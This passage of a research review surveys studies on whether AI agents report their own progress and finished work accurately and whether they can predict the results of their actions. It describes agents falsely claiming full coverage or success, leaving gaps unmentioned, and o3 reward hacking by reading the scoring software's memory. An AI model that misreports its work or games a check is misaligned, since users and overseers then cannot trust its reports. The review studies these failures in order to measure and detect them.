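The test closest to a self-query used 1,677 useful but untagged replies from three models. Wang and colleagues first gave each model its own reply back, followed by a line break, and let it continue, which produced the correct tag in 45.1% of cases. They then asked the model, in a separate request, to classify the stage of the task. It answered correctly in 98.12% of 2,654 such requests, which included all of the earlier replies.

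This suggests that the models could often have named the stage when they left out the tag. However, the correct answer was NEEDS_INFO in all these cases, so a model that always gave this answer would have scored 100%. The test doesn't show that models can answer the question mid-task, where most of the wrong tags in τ²-bench occurred.

Asking the same question did not help when the model had already given a wrong answer. Six models had reported COMPLETED although a step remained, and they repeated it in all 820 follow-ups. Even with the wrong tag deleted from the history, no model answered correctly more than 0.6% of the time. An operator who asks "Are you sure you're finished?" may therefore get the same wrong answer again. These answers do not show whether the activations encoded the correct stage.

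An older study got better results with direct questions. Bishop and colleagues (2024), whose results Wang and colleagues summarize, prompted an agent that operates a phone or computer interface to describe its progress at every step. On 40 tasks, its answers agreed with human annotators 87.4% of the time about how far it had got and 97.3% of the time about completion. However, the study didn't compare early, middle and late stages, and it checked the answers against human judgment instead of a replayed environment.

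### Reminders, reasoning and a withdrawn tool

Reminding models of the instruction did not fix the problem, which suggests that they hadn't simply forgotten it. Across all five checkpoints, the reminder improved no model by more than 9.3 percentage points, while most of the gaps were between 29 and 89 points. As the table above shows, the reminder made models less likely to leave out the tag, but they were about as likely as before to call tools instead of reporting.

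Letting the models reason before answering didn't help much either. In the four models where Wang and colleagues could verify that the setting worked, reasoning changed the score at the earlier checkpoints by −12.5 to +7.5 points. In one of them, the share of missing tags fell from 36.9% to 20.6%, but unwanted tool calls rose from 21.4% to 39.7%.

When the models had to add a tag only once, to the final reply, they followed the instruction 99.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the stage tag and 43.7% for an ordinary sentence about whether the task was still in progress. They could evidently remember an instruction and write a tag in the right format, but they had trouble following an instruction repeatedly while doing other work.

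In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to change what the models reported without changing the progress of the task. After the first step, they took away the tool needed for the second and added a note that another system would handle it. In the meeting example, the participants still haven't heard about the change, so the correct tag is still the one for unfinished work. Across nine models, the share of responses that falsely reported completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The share with any tag also rose, from 30.7% to 75.8%.

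As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the models may have used COMPLETED to mean that they had nothing left to do, without believing that the participants had been notified. The experiment also changed two things at once, so the rise is the combined effect of the missing tool and the note.

The transfers on τ²-bench are similarly ambiguous, but there the newest models made the opposite choice. They seldom wrote COMPLETED after transferring a customer to a human, although the benchmark counted the task as done. "Is the task finished?" can refer to the agent's share of the work or the user's whole request, so a harness that depends on the answer should specify which.

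### When the report decides whether to stop

To test how such reports affect the work, Wang and colleagues had eight models carry out the 12 scenarios in a live environment, with 576 runs for each of two harness designs. The first harness checked each text reply for a tag and ended the session if the tag was missing or was COMPLETED. The second used no tags and handed control back to the user whenever the model replied without a tool call, much as the Codex loop does.

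The models completed 40.8% of tasks with tags and 53.8% without them, a difference of 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 7.1 to 19.4).

Wang and colleagues caution that this isn't the effect of the stopping rule alone, because only the first design included the reporting instructions in the prompt. The harness was also unusually strict: it ended the session at the first missing tag without asking the agent to supply it. Missing tags ended 22.7% of the runs in the first design, while false reports of completion ended only 1.6%. Wang and colleagues don't attribute the 13 points to either kind of stop.

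The average also depends heavily on one small Qwen model, which completed 2 of its 72 runs with tags and 51 without. The other seven models completed 46% of their runs with tags and 51% without. One of those seven did much better with tags, completing 50 runs compared with 32 without.

In a third design, the harness checked the environment to see whether the task was finished, and told the model to continue if it wasn't. This raised completion to 81.1%, but only when the message also told the model to use default values for any missing details. Without that instruction, the models completed 40.8% of tasks, the same as with tags. Checking the environment keeps the harness from stopping too early, but it doesn't give the agent what it needs to continue.

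### Agents that have to see where they are

In the experiments above, the agent reads about its situation in text. An embodied agent, which acts through a real or simulated body, may have to judge its progress from camera images. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated houses. The agent receives one image per step from its own viewpoint and can look back over at most 20 turns. It gets no feedback on whether an action worked. It must end each episode with a report, such as "success" or, if the task was to check a lamp, "off".

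Chen and colleagues give each episode two scores. The first records whether the required condition holds in the simulated house, and the second also requires a final report that matches the true state. They tested 20 models on 1,000 episodes and analyzed ten of them in detail.

Two models met the goal about equally often but differed sharply in how often they also reported correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 met the goal in 40.4% of episodes and also reported correctly in 37.1%. InternVL3.5-38B met it in 39.9% but also reported correctly in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL met the goal, it used up its remaining steps without reporting, mostly moving around the house.

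The missing reports are as ambiguous as those in StageIF. The agent may not have recognized that the lamp was on, or it may have recognized this and failed to end the episode. The behaviour that Chen and colleagues recorded doesn't show which.

Other models reported success too readily. GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% of its episodes by falsely reporting success, and Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, ended 69.9% that way. Across the ten models, 65–88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Some of these agents may have misjudged the scene, while others may have reported success just to end the episode.

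The checking tasks are more revealing because the agent only has to look at an object and report whether it is on or off, or open or closed. GPT-5.4 met the first score's condition in 92.8% of these episodes but reported the object's state correctly in only 72.0%, a gap that a difficult series of movements can't explain.

Chen and colleagues also tried telling the agent after each action if an object was out of reach or something blocked its path. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of reaching the goal rose by 13.9 percentage points and its rate of correct reports by 13.0. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its rate of correct reports rose by less than one point. It spent longer on each episode and more often ended without a report. The feedback thus helped most where the model already reported well on the goals it reached.

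An agent may also have to work out which figure in a scene it controls. *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* (2025) tests this in a grid world where the model must steer its figure to a goal. People first identify their figure and then navigate. GPT-4o identified its figure with nearly optimal efficiency. o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, lacked this ability, but o3, another reasoning model, had it. The study attributes o3's success to more advanced training methods, but the three models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause. The task does show that an agent sometimes has to act to learn where it is, for instance by making a move and seeing which figure changes position.

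### Progress that the context doesn't show

An agent can't answer some questions about its progress from its context. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) gave an agent a small website and told it to increase the number of sign-ups. In each cycle, the agent edited the site and explained its change. A separate program then calculated how many of a fixed group of simulated visitors would sign up. The agent had no access to this program, which ran on an isolated network.

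In each of 54 cycles, the agent claimed that its change was an improvement, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. The agent made each claim before sign-ups were measured, so this is partly a failure to predict the effect of an edit. But a loop that accepts such claims will record steady progress whether or not sign-ups rise.

Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change. They ran each one three times for six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups:

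| Who decided | Average highest level reached | Average final level |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one run that relied on the agent's claims, the first three edits removed unnecessary steps and added a clear headline, raising sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three also followed standard marketing advice, such as adding a customer quotation, but they reduced sign-ups to 91. The loop recorded all six edits as improvements.

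The stronger model accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the useful ones. It could read the whole page, but the page didn't show how the simulated visitors would respond. When Park and Choi replaced the goal with five requirements that anyone could check on the page, such as an email field and text of 40 to 80 words, the same model made neither mistake. The agent's own claims were still an unreliable test, and half of the changes accepted on that basis achieved nothing.

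The experiment was a small pilot, and its numbers depend on how Park and Choi programmed the visitors. If they had programmed customer quotations to attract visitors, the agent's later edits would have looked much better. The program also counted only sign-ups, so it recorded an improvement when the agent removed the email verification step. The stronger model had rejected that change because it would let in unverified accounts.

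## Can an agent say what it has already done?

An agent usually finishes a task with a report on its work. Users often read this report instead of the transcript, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. The report can be wrong about what the agent did or about the result. In the file-copying example, suppose the agent reports that it opened every copy to check it, but the transcript contains no command that opened the copies. That report is an overclaim, even if all the copies are perfect. If the agent reports that all 40 copies exist but the disk holds only 38, the report is a false success, even if the agent issued all 40 commands.

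### File reviews that skip files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures overclaims with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. In three of them, the agent looks for security risks in a billing service (100 files), weaknesses in a cloud infrastructure setup (100 files), or problems that should stop the release of a payments service (221 files). In the other two, it checks 240 mathematical proofs or plans a software team's next few weeks from 519 documents. The agent has to write a one-page brief. The prompt also asks it to report how it scoped its review, so it has this instruction before it starts the review.

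Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line harnesses, and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. There were 1,140 runs in total.

A program checked the tool results to find out which files the agent had opened. It used a lenient rule, counting a file as opened if the results contained at least one line that appears in no other file. If any files were unopened, Claude Opus 4.8 received a list of them and only had to decide whether the agent's report disclosed the gap, left it out, or falsely claimed full coverage. When Smyth and colleagues repeated this classification eight times, 91% of the reports got the same label every time.

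Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of these (52.8%), the agent claimed full coverage, and in another 213 (27.5%), it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. In the remaining 152, the agent said it hadn't covered everything.

The last column of this table is explained below:

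| Model | All files opened | False claim of full coverage | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted | Most that claims of full coverage could be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 55% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 39% |
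| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 56% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 51% |
| All models | 366 | 409 | 213 | 152 | 47% |

The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The models also misled in different ways. Opus 5 always either admitted that its review was incomplete or claimed full coverage. Grok-4.6 made only eight false claims, so it would rank best on a test that counted only those, but in 54 runs it did not mention that its review was incomplete.

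Some of the false claims were far from the truth. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them. Agents could also report their reading accurately. In one proof review, Opus 5 told the user that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the main gap was the 113 it had not read.

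False claims were about equally common whether a run had covered less than a tenth of the material or almost all of it.

### What a claim of full coverage is worth

To judge whether a claim of full coverage is true, a user needs to know what share of the reports that make this claim come from complete reviews. The rates above don't give that share directly, because they are calculated over the incomplete reviews.

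Smyth and colleagues didn't count how many of the 366 complete reviews came with such a claim. The most favourable assumption is that all of them did. There would then be 775 claims of full coverage, and the share of true ones would be

366 / (366 + 409) = 47%.

This is an upper limit. If only half of the complete reviews came with the claim, the share would drop to 183 / (183 + 409), or 31%.

A user who knew the overall results would expect 32% of the reviews to be complete before reading a report. If the claim followed complete and incomplete reviews equally often, in 52.8% of cases, it would leave that figure at 32% and be worthless as evidence. On the most favourable assumption, the claim raises the figure by 15 percentage points.

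A claim to have read every line would be even less reliable. Only 19.3% of runs, or about 220, covered every line that could be checked. At least 409 such claims were false, so at most 35% (220 of 629) could be true.

These numbers apply only to these five tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. On a task that agents nearly always complete, the same calculation would give a much higher figure.

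### Subagents and missed defects

An agent can hand part of its reading to subagents, which are further model instances that report back to it. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, and either required subagents or prohibited them:

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reviews | 258 of 600 | 405 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
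| False claims of full coverage | 207 | 98 |
| Planted defects found | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Subagents made the reviews more thorough, but the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading more often. The user was still better off overall. Without subagents, at most 55% of claims of full coverage could be true, compared with at most 81% with them, because more reviews were complete.

The increase from 80.7% to 93.8% doesn't establish that delegation makes agents less honest, because agents left different reviews incomplete in the two conditions. GPT-5.6-terra, which almost always gave misleading reports on its incomplete reviews, accounted for a third of all incomplete reviews when subagents were required and about a fifth when they weren't. Delegation also creates a source of error, because the main agent may know only what its subagents told it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging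 that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

Smyth and colleagues hid one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%.

Falsely claiming a complete review doesn't itself cause an agent to miss defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8% of defects, more than those that made the false claim, partly because many of their runs were on the proof task, where defects were hard to spot. But their users at least knew the review was incomplete.

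### Success that the database contradicts

An agent can do every step it reports and still leave the task undone. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with the final state of the environment on two benchmarks.

The first is τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Wang and colleagues used for their stage tags. Advani took 9,876 existing runs by eight models and looked at the 1,730 that failed. A program searched each closing message for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". It labelled 616 failures (36%) as false successes and 753 (44%) as honest failures, and couldn't classify the rest. In one example, an airline agent told the customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it.

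GPT-5.2 presented 13% of its failures as successes, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, did so for 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The type of task also mattered. False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% or 48% in retail (Advani gives both figures), but only 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the result independently, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. However, telecom is the only group of tasks with this check, and it also differs from the others in other ways.

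The second benchmark, AppWorld, gives coding agents tasks in simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its prose. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, and Advani excluded them because their reports carried no information. Agents using the other two designs wrote a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those (75.8%) they wrote "success".

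That figure leaves out 1,042 runs in which these agents stopped without writing any status. If those runs also count as failures, the agents claimed success in 49% of failures.

A user needs to know how often a report of success is true, which can also be calculated from Advani's counts. The two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, but 1,425 of these reports were false, so only 29% were true. All 454 reports of "fail" were correct. On τ²-bench, 8,146 runs succeeded. If the agent claimed success in all of them, then 8,146 of 8,762 such claims, or 93%, were true. The percentages differ largely because agents succeeded far more often on τ²-bench. The AppWorld runs also come from old models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and don't show how often a current agent would claim success.

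### Why a judge can miss what a database check finds

Developers often use a second language model as a judge, which reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. If the task was to issue a refund, a database query can show whether the refund exists, but the judge has to infer this from the transcript, much of which the agent wrote.

Advani tested five judge models with several prompts on the τ²-bench runs. The score was the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more doubtful than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64.

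Among failed runs, the judges were more inclined to believe that the task was complete when the agent claimed success in its closing message than when it admitted failure. But that message can't be the only cause of the judges' errors, because the 0.64 came from a test in which the judge didn't see it. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, didn't help either.

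The labels may have made the judges look somewhat worse than they were. A run counted as a false success if the task failed and the closing message contained a phrase such as "has been cancelled". This can also include runs in which the agent truthfully reports a cancellation it shouldn't have made. A judge that finds the cancellation in the transcript has some reason to accept the report.

The best judge scored 0.54 on AppWorld, but this score is a poor measure of how well it judged, because the test contained only failed runs. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored about 0.5.

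A simple classifier trained on labelled τ²-bench runs did better than the judges, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and it has to learn the vocabulary of each new domain.

OverclaimBench avoids most of this problem by using a program to determine which files the agent opened, so the judge only has to interpret the claims about them in the agent's report.

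### Reports from everyday coding

Benchmarks can't establish how often agents misreport their work in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). The sessions came from early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs and who may not be typical developers.

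This rate isn't comparable with the ones above because it covers every kind of claim about the work. A report counts among the 162 even if its only error is a wrong explanation of a bug.

Yang and colleagues analyzed the errors in a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Only 13 of the claims (3.8%) misstated which actions the agent had taken or when. In 69.3% of the claims, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had taken all of these steps, but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the user's request was still unfulfilled. In another session, the agent cut a code checker's output down to a line that gave the number of files checked, which showed only that the check had run, and then reported that everything was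 clean.

Outright inventions may therefore be a small part of the problem in everyday coding, but the sample isn't enough to establish this because it includes only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted. Users may notice a broken feature more easily than a check the agent never ran.

Newer models can find many of these errors. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the transcript up to the report and asked whether the report contained unfaithful claims. It found 60% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 79% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. With instructions based on the common types of error, those figures rose to 87% and 91%. This task differs from Advani's because the annotators checked the claims against the transcript, not a database. The annotations may share some of the detector's mistakes.

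Developers now track such errors in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models measure "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists a dramatic reduction in misleading claims about the model's own actions. Anthropic also reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, but this finding concerns answers in general, not reports of finished work. Each developer designs its own tests, so none of these measures can confirm or refute the results from OverclaimBench.

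### Asking the agent afterwards

Asking the agent directly, "Did you read all the files?", might help, but OverclaimBench doesn't test this. The original task includes a request for an account of the review, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoided questioning the agents afterwards so that the runs would seem less like a test.

The sessions Yang and colleagues studied include such questions. In one, the agent reported that the number of pending to-do items had risen from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that had happened, the agent listed the folder, counted 10 items and corrected its report. In the session with the misdirected upload, the user pointed out that the original request still showed conflicts. The agent inspected the settings and eventually found that it had uploaded to the wrong place.

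These cases show that an agent can correct itself, but not how often it does, because Yang and colleagues included a case only if the agent admitted the error. Resolving a false report took a median of three user messages. In both examples, the user named something specific that looked wrong, and the agent used its tools to look again. Wang and colleagues' models had no such help when asked again about the stage of a task, and they repeated their wrong answers.

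An older experiment asked a model to judge its action rather than say whether it had taken it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, an OpenAI model from that year, cheated on programming tasks. For example, when told to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer and returned it. METR, an organization that tests AI models, then asked o3 whether its plan or action adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. But on some other tasks where it had cheated, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted.

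METR takes the ten negative answers as a sign that o3 was aware of its cheating. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because the plan was still in the context when o3 was asked, and another model reading the same plan might well have given the same answer. The experiment shows that o3 could recognize the plan as cheating once asked, but not that it did so while writing it.

The agents also described their cheating openly in the transcript, so an agent can break a task's rules without misreporting its work. But o3 invented actions in other settings. The research group Transluce investigated a pre-release version of o3 in 2025, and Smyth and colleagues cite Transluce's report as evidence that models claim actions they never took.

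### Possible explanations

A false report doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim without reference to intent, and at least four explanations fit their results. More than one may be true, since the first three concern what happens during a run and the fourth concerns how training shaped the model.

The record of the work may have dropped out of the context before the agent wrote its report. This is plausible for long sessions with compaction, but it can't explain much of what OverclaimBench found. The files for the security task come to about 17,000 tokens, or 3.5% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. Even the proof task, by far the largest, fits. One could test this explanation by having the agent write its report once with the complete transcript in context and once with only a summary.

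The agent may instead have the record but not consult it. To find out whether it has read all 240 files, an agent has to compare a list of the files with the results of its own commands, and it can easily overlook a file it never opened. It might also print many files with one command and not notice that the output was cut short. If this is the main cause, false claims should become rare when the harness gives the agent a list of the files it opened, or makes the agent write that list before it writes the report.

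A third possibility is that the agent writes what reports on such work usually contain. The proof task offers some evidence for this. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to check. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. One could test this possibility with synthetic histories in which an agent has done the same job in an unusual way. If the agent's report still described the usual procedure, it would be based on habit rather than the record.

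Finally, training may have rewarded apparent success. A grader that sees only the final report can't tell whether the agent did the work or just described it convincingly, and may rate an honest admission of unfinished work lower than a false claim to have finished. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI gave this explanation for o3's false claims about its actions. OpenAI later trained models to admit when a task was impossible. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, yet their reports were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Training on impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are merely tedious, because the two may be too different.

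Training could also have this effect without ever rewarding a false report. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, training would not have taught it to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on tasks where doing the work takes much longer than claiming to have done it. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need to check the training records for false reports that earned high rewards. They could also train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, one with a grader that reads only the final report and the other with a grader that checks the report against the transcript. Smyth and colleagues did neither, and they leave the cause open.

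## How well can an agent predict what an action would do?

Researchers test how well an agent can predict the result of an action by recording the model's prediction, running the action, and comparing the prediction with what happened. Most of these tests use next-observation prediction, in which the model predicts the text the agent will read next, such as the output of a command. They don't measure whether agents act on their predictions.

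### A hidden state and a visible result

Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, describe what happens in two stages. The action changes the environment state, most of which the agent can't see, and the new state then produces the text that the agent reads. As a formula,

P(o′ | s, a) = Σ Ω(o′ | s′) × T(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′. As before, s is the current state and a is the action. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action turns s into s′, so T now allows for chance instead of giving a single next state. The new symbol o′ is the observation, meaning the text that comes back, and Ω(o′ | s′) is the probability of getting that text if the new state is s′.

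Suppose an agent sends a request to a booking service. 90% of bookings go through, and the service always replies "OK" to these. The other 10% fail, but the service still replies "OK" to a fifth of them. An agent that predicts "OK" will be right with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, but about 2% of the "OK" replies it reads will be for bookings that failed.

A correct prediction of the next observation can therefore miss the consequence that matters. In the file-copying example, the command that deletes the originals would normally print nothing, so an agent that predicts "no output" is right whether the command destroys two files or 17.

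The formula also assumes that the predictor has access to s. A language model has only its context c, so it computes something closer to P(o′ | c, a). If c leaves out something that affects the result, the prediction can be wrong even when the reasoning is sound, as with the file-copying agent whose summary left out the two errors.

### From text games to working software

Early tests avoided this problem by giving the model the current state. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) introduced a set of 76,369 moves from text games. The model had to predict the game's state after each move. On moves that changed something non-trivial, the best accuracy was 59.9%.

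Moves that change nothing are easier to predict. A year later, *RLVR-World* (2025) trained a model on the same data with a reward for exactly correct answers. The model was right on 73.6% of moves that left the state unchanged but only 33.1% of the others, and 57.0% overall. These figures imply that about 59% of the test moves changed nothing, so a program that always copied the old state would have scored about 59%, slightly more than the trained model.

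*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) tests prediction in the software that agents use, rather than in games. Its benchmark, AgentWorldBench, has 2,170 samples from real agent runs in seven domains, including command lines, web search, programming tools and phone apps. The model reads the history and the agent's next action, then predicts what the environment will return. A second language model grades the prediction against the real response on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and consistency with earlier steps.

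If a command prints a file whose contents are in the history, the grading requires an exact prediction. Any plausible value is acceptable for a timestamp or a process number, because nobody could predict those.

A large Qwen model trained for this task had the best overall score, 58.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 without such training. These scores are average grades, not the percentage of predictions that were correct. The best score on tool calls through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to services, was 70.1. The best on web search was only 37.8, as good reasoning helps little if the answer is on a web page that the model hasn't seen.

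### Predictions in an agent's own reasoning

The Qwen Team also looked at predictions an agent makes without being asked. They trained a smaller Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without tool calls, to predict single observations. They then ran it as an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and searched its reasoning for turns where it explicitly predicted how the environment would respond. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the actual response in meaning. Accuracy was 69.9% before the training and 78.3% after it.

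In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected messages to the list's address because it didn't recognize the recipient. Before the training, the model predicted that a new routing rule would be enough, on the assumption that the server checked recipients after routing. The trained model correctly predicted that the server would reject the message before applying the routing rule. Both versions had seen the same error message, but the earlier one was wrong about how the server works, so its mistake concerned T more than s.

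The 78.3% covers only the turns in which the model made a prediction. If it made predictions on 40 of 100 turns and got 31 right, it would score about 78% no matter how it would have done on the other 60. Outcomes may well be harder to foresee on the turns it skipped. Training may also have changed which turns contain predictions, so part of the improvement could come from easier cases. An operator can ask the agent about an action's consequences at any turn, so 78.3% may overestimate the accuracy of its answers.

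### Several steps ahead

An agent that asks what a single command will do can run it and read the result before it asks again. A question about a whole plan, such as "What will happen if I run these five commands?", is harder because no real result arrives in between. If each prediction were right 78.3% of the time and errors were independent, the chance of getting all five right would be

0.783⁵ ≈ 0.29.

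For ten steps it would be about 9%. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* similarly calculated that its best score of 59.9% would fall to less than 1% after ten steps.

Real errors aren't independent, however, because one wrong belief can cause many wrong predictions. An agent that is mistaken about which folder it is in may be wrong about every command that follows. In the extreme case, a model would be right about every step in 78.3% of plans and wrong about every step in the rest. Its accuracy per step would still be 78.3%, and so would its chance of getting five steps in a row right.

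Other effects lower the chance. The Qwen Team measured accuracy while the agent was receiving real results, which can correct a mistaken belief before the next prediction. When the model plans without running any actions, it has to build on its own predictions. Even if these are all correct, they may not reveal enough about the hidden state. For example, when a command prints nothing, its output doesn't show whether it had any effect, and this may only matter three commands later.

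Some steps are also harder to predict than others. An agent can easily predict the result of changing folders, but not of running a large test suite. The 29% is therefore a rough guide to how quickly small errors add up, and the measured figure for actual five-step plans could be well above or below it.

### Predicting what a program will print

Good predictions are especially useful when an action is slow. An agent that develops machine-learning programs may wait hours for one to run, only to learn that it crashed. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict the result from the program's code, a description of the data, the installed software packages and the time limit. They trained it on 497,056 programs that agents had already run, more than half of which had crashed.

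They tested it on 1,700 other programs for the same 17 tasks. The last column below covers the validation score, which a program computes on data it held back from training. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 5% of the real score.

| Predictor | Printed output | Type of error, if any | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a prompt | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, with a prompt | 17.8% | 27.5% | 16.3% |
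| Copying the result of the most similar past program | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |

A language model judged whether the predicted output matched the real one, and it agreed with human labels 96.7% of the time.

The third row shows how much a predictor can gain just from having seen the task before. Copying an old result gives a fairly good estimate of the validation score, because programs for the same task tend to get similar scores. Copying does much worse on the printed output, since one changed line can cause a different error. MLE-World predicts both much better, so it must have learned something about how code leads to results.

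It is less clear how well this carries over to new tasks. Ko and colleagues also trained a version on all but three of the tasks and tested it on those three. It predicted the output correctly for 53.3% of the programs, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek's model when allowed to reason first. The lead was 37 percentage points on familiar tasks but only 11 on new ones.

The errors also depended on the information available to the predictor. MLE-World caught every syntax error, because a syntax error is visible in the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time. Running time depends on the size of the data and the model, and the predictor has to estimate it without running anything.

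MLE-World gives a rough indication of when to trust its predictions. It first predicts which type of error a program will produce, if any, and the probability it assigns to this choice serves as a confidence score. When Ko and colleagues sorted the programs into five groups by this score, accuracy rose with confidence.

MLE-World is a separate world model that the agent can consult. The first two rows of the table are closer to asking the agent itself, because there general-purpose models answered from a prompt. Neither of those models was among the strongest of 2026.

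### Looking things up before answering

In agentic world modeling, a method from Li and colleagues, the agent's own model predicts what an action would do, but it can first check the real environment for facts missing from its context. It can make up to six lookups per prediction, such as reading a file, listing a folder or querying a database, but it isn't allowed to change anything. It can also run a short Python program on what it finds. For example, if the action would replace a word throughout a document, the program makes the replacement in a copy of the text, so the model doesn't have to retype the document.

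They tested this with a Qwen model on 64 tasks from each of two benchmarks, AppWorld (the simulated personal apps that Advani used) and OfficeBench (documents, spreadsheets and email). After each prediction, the real action ran and its result went into the history, so the test measured prediction one step at a time.

| How the model predicted | AppWorld | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed description of the environment | 6.9% | 5.9% |
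| With look-ups and Python | 41.1% | 82.2% |

With the fixed description, the model sometimes predicted that a folder was empty or that there were no transactions, because the relevant records weren't in its prompt. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of look-ups from the benefit of Python. On AppWorld, the model was still wrong more often than right.

The fixed description came from the same records, but someone has to choose its contents before the model starts its search. This is hard when each record points to the next. A customer's record may name an account, the account may fall under a policy, and the policy may contain an exception that determines whether a refund goes through.

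Li and colleagues prove how large the difference can be in the worst case. Suppose the decisive fact is D look-ups away, and at each stage the next record could be any of K. A predictor that reads one record at a time needs at most D + 1 look-ups. A predictor that must choose all its look-ups in advance needs at least

(1 − δ − 1/β) × K^D,

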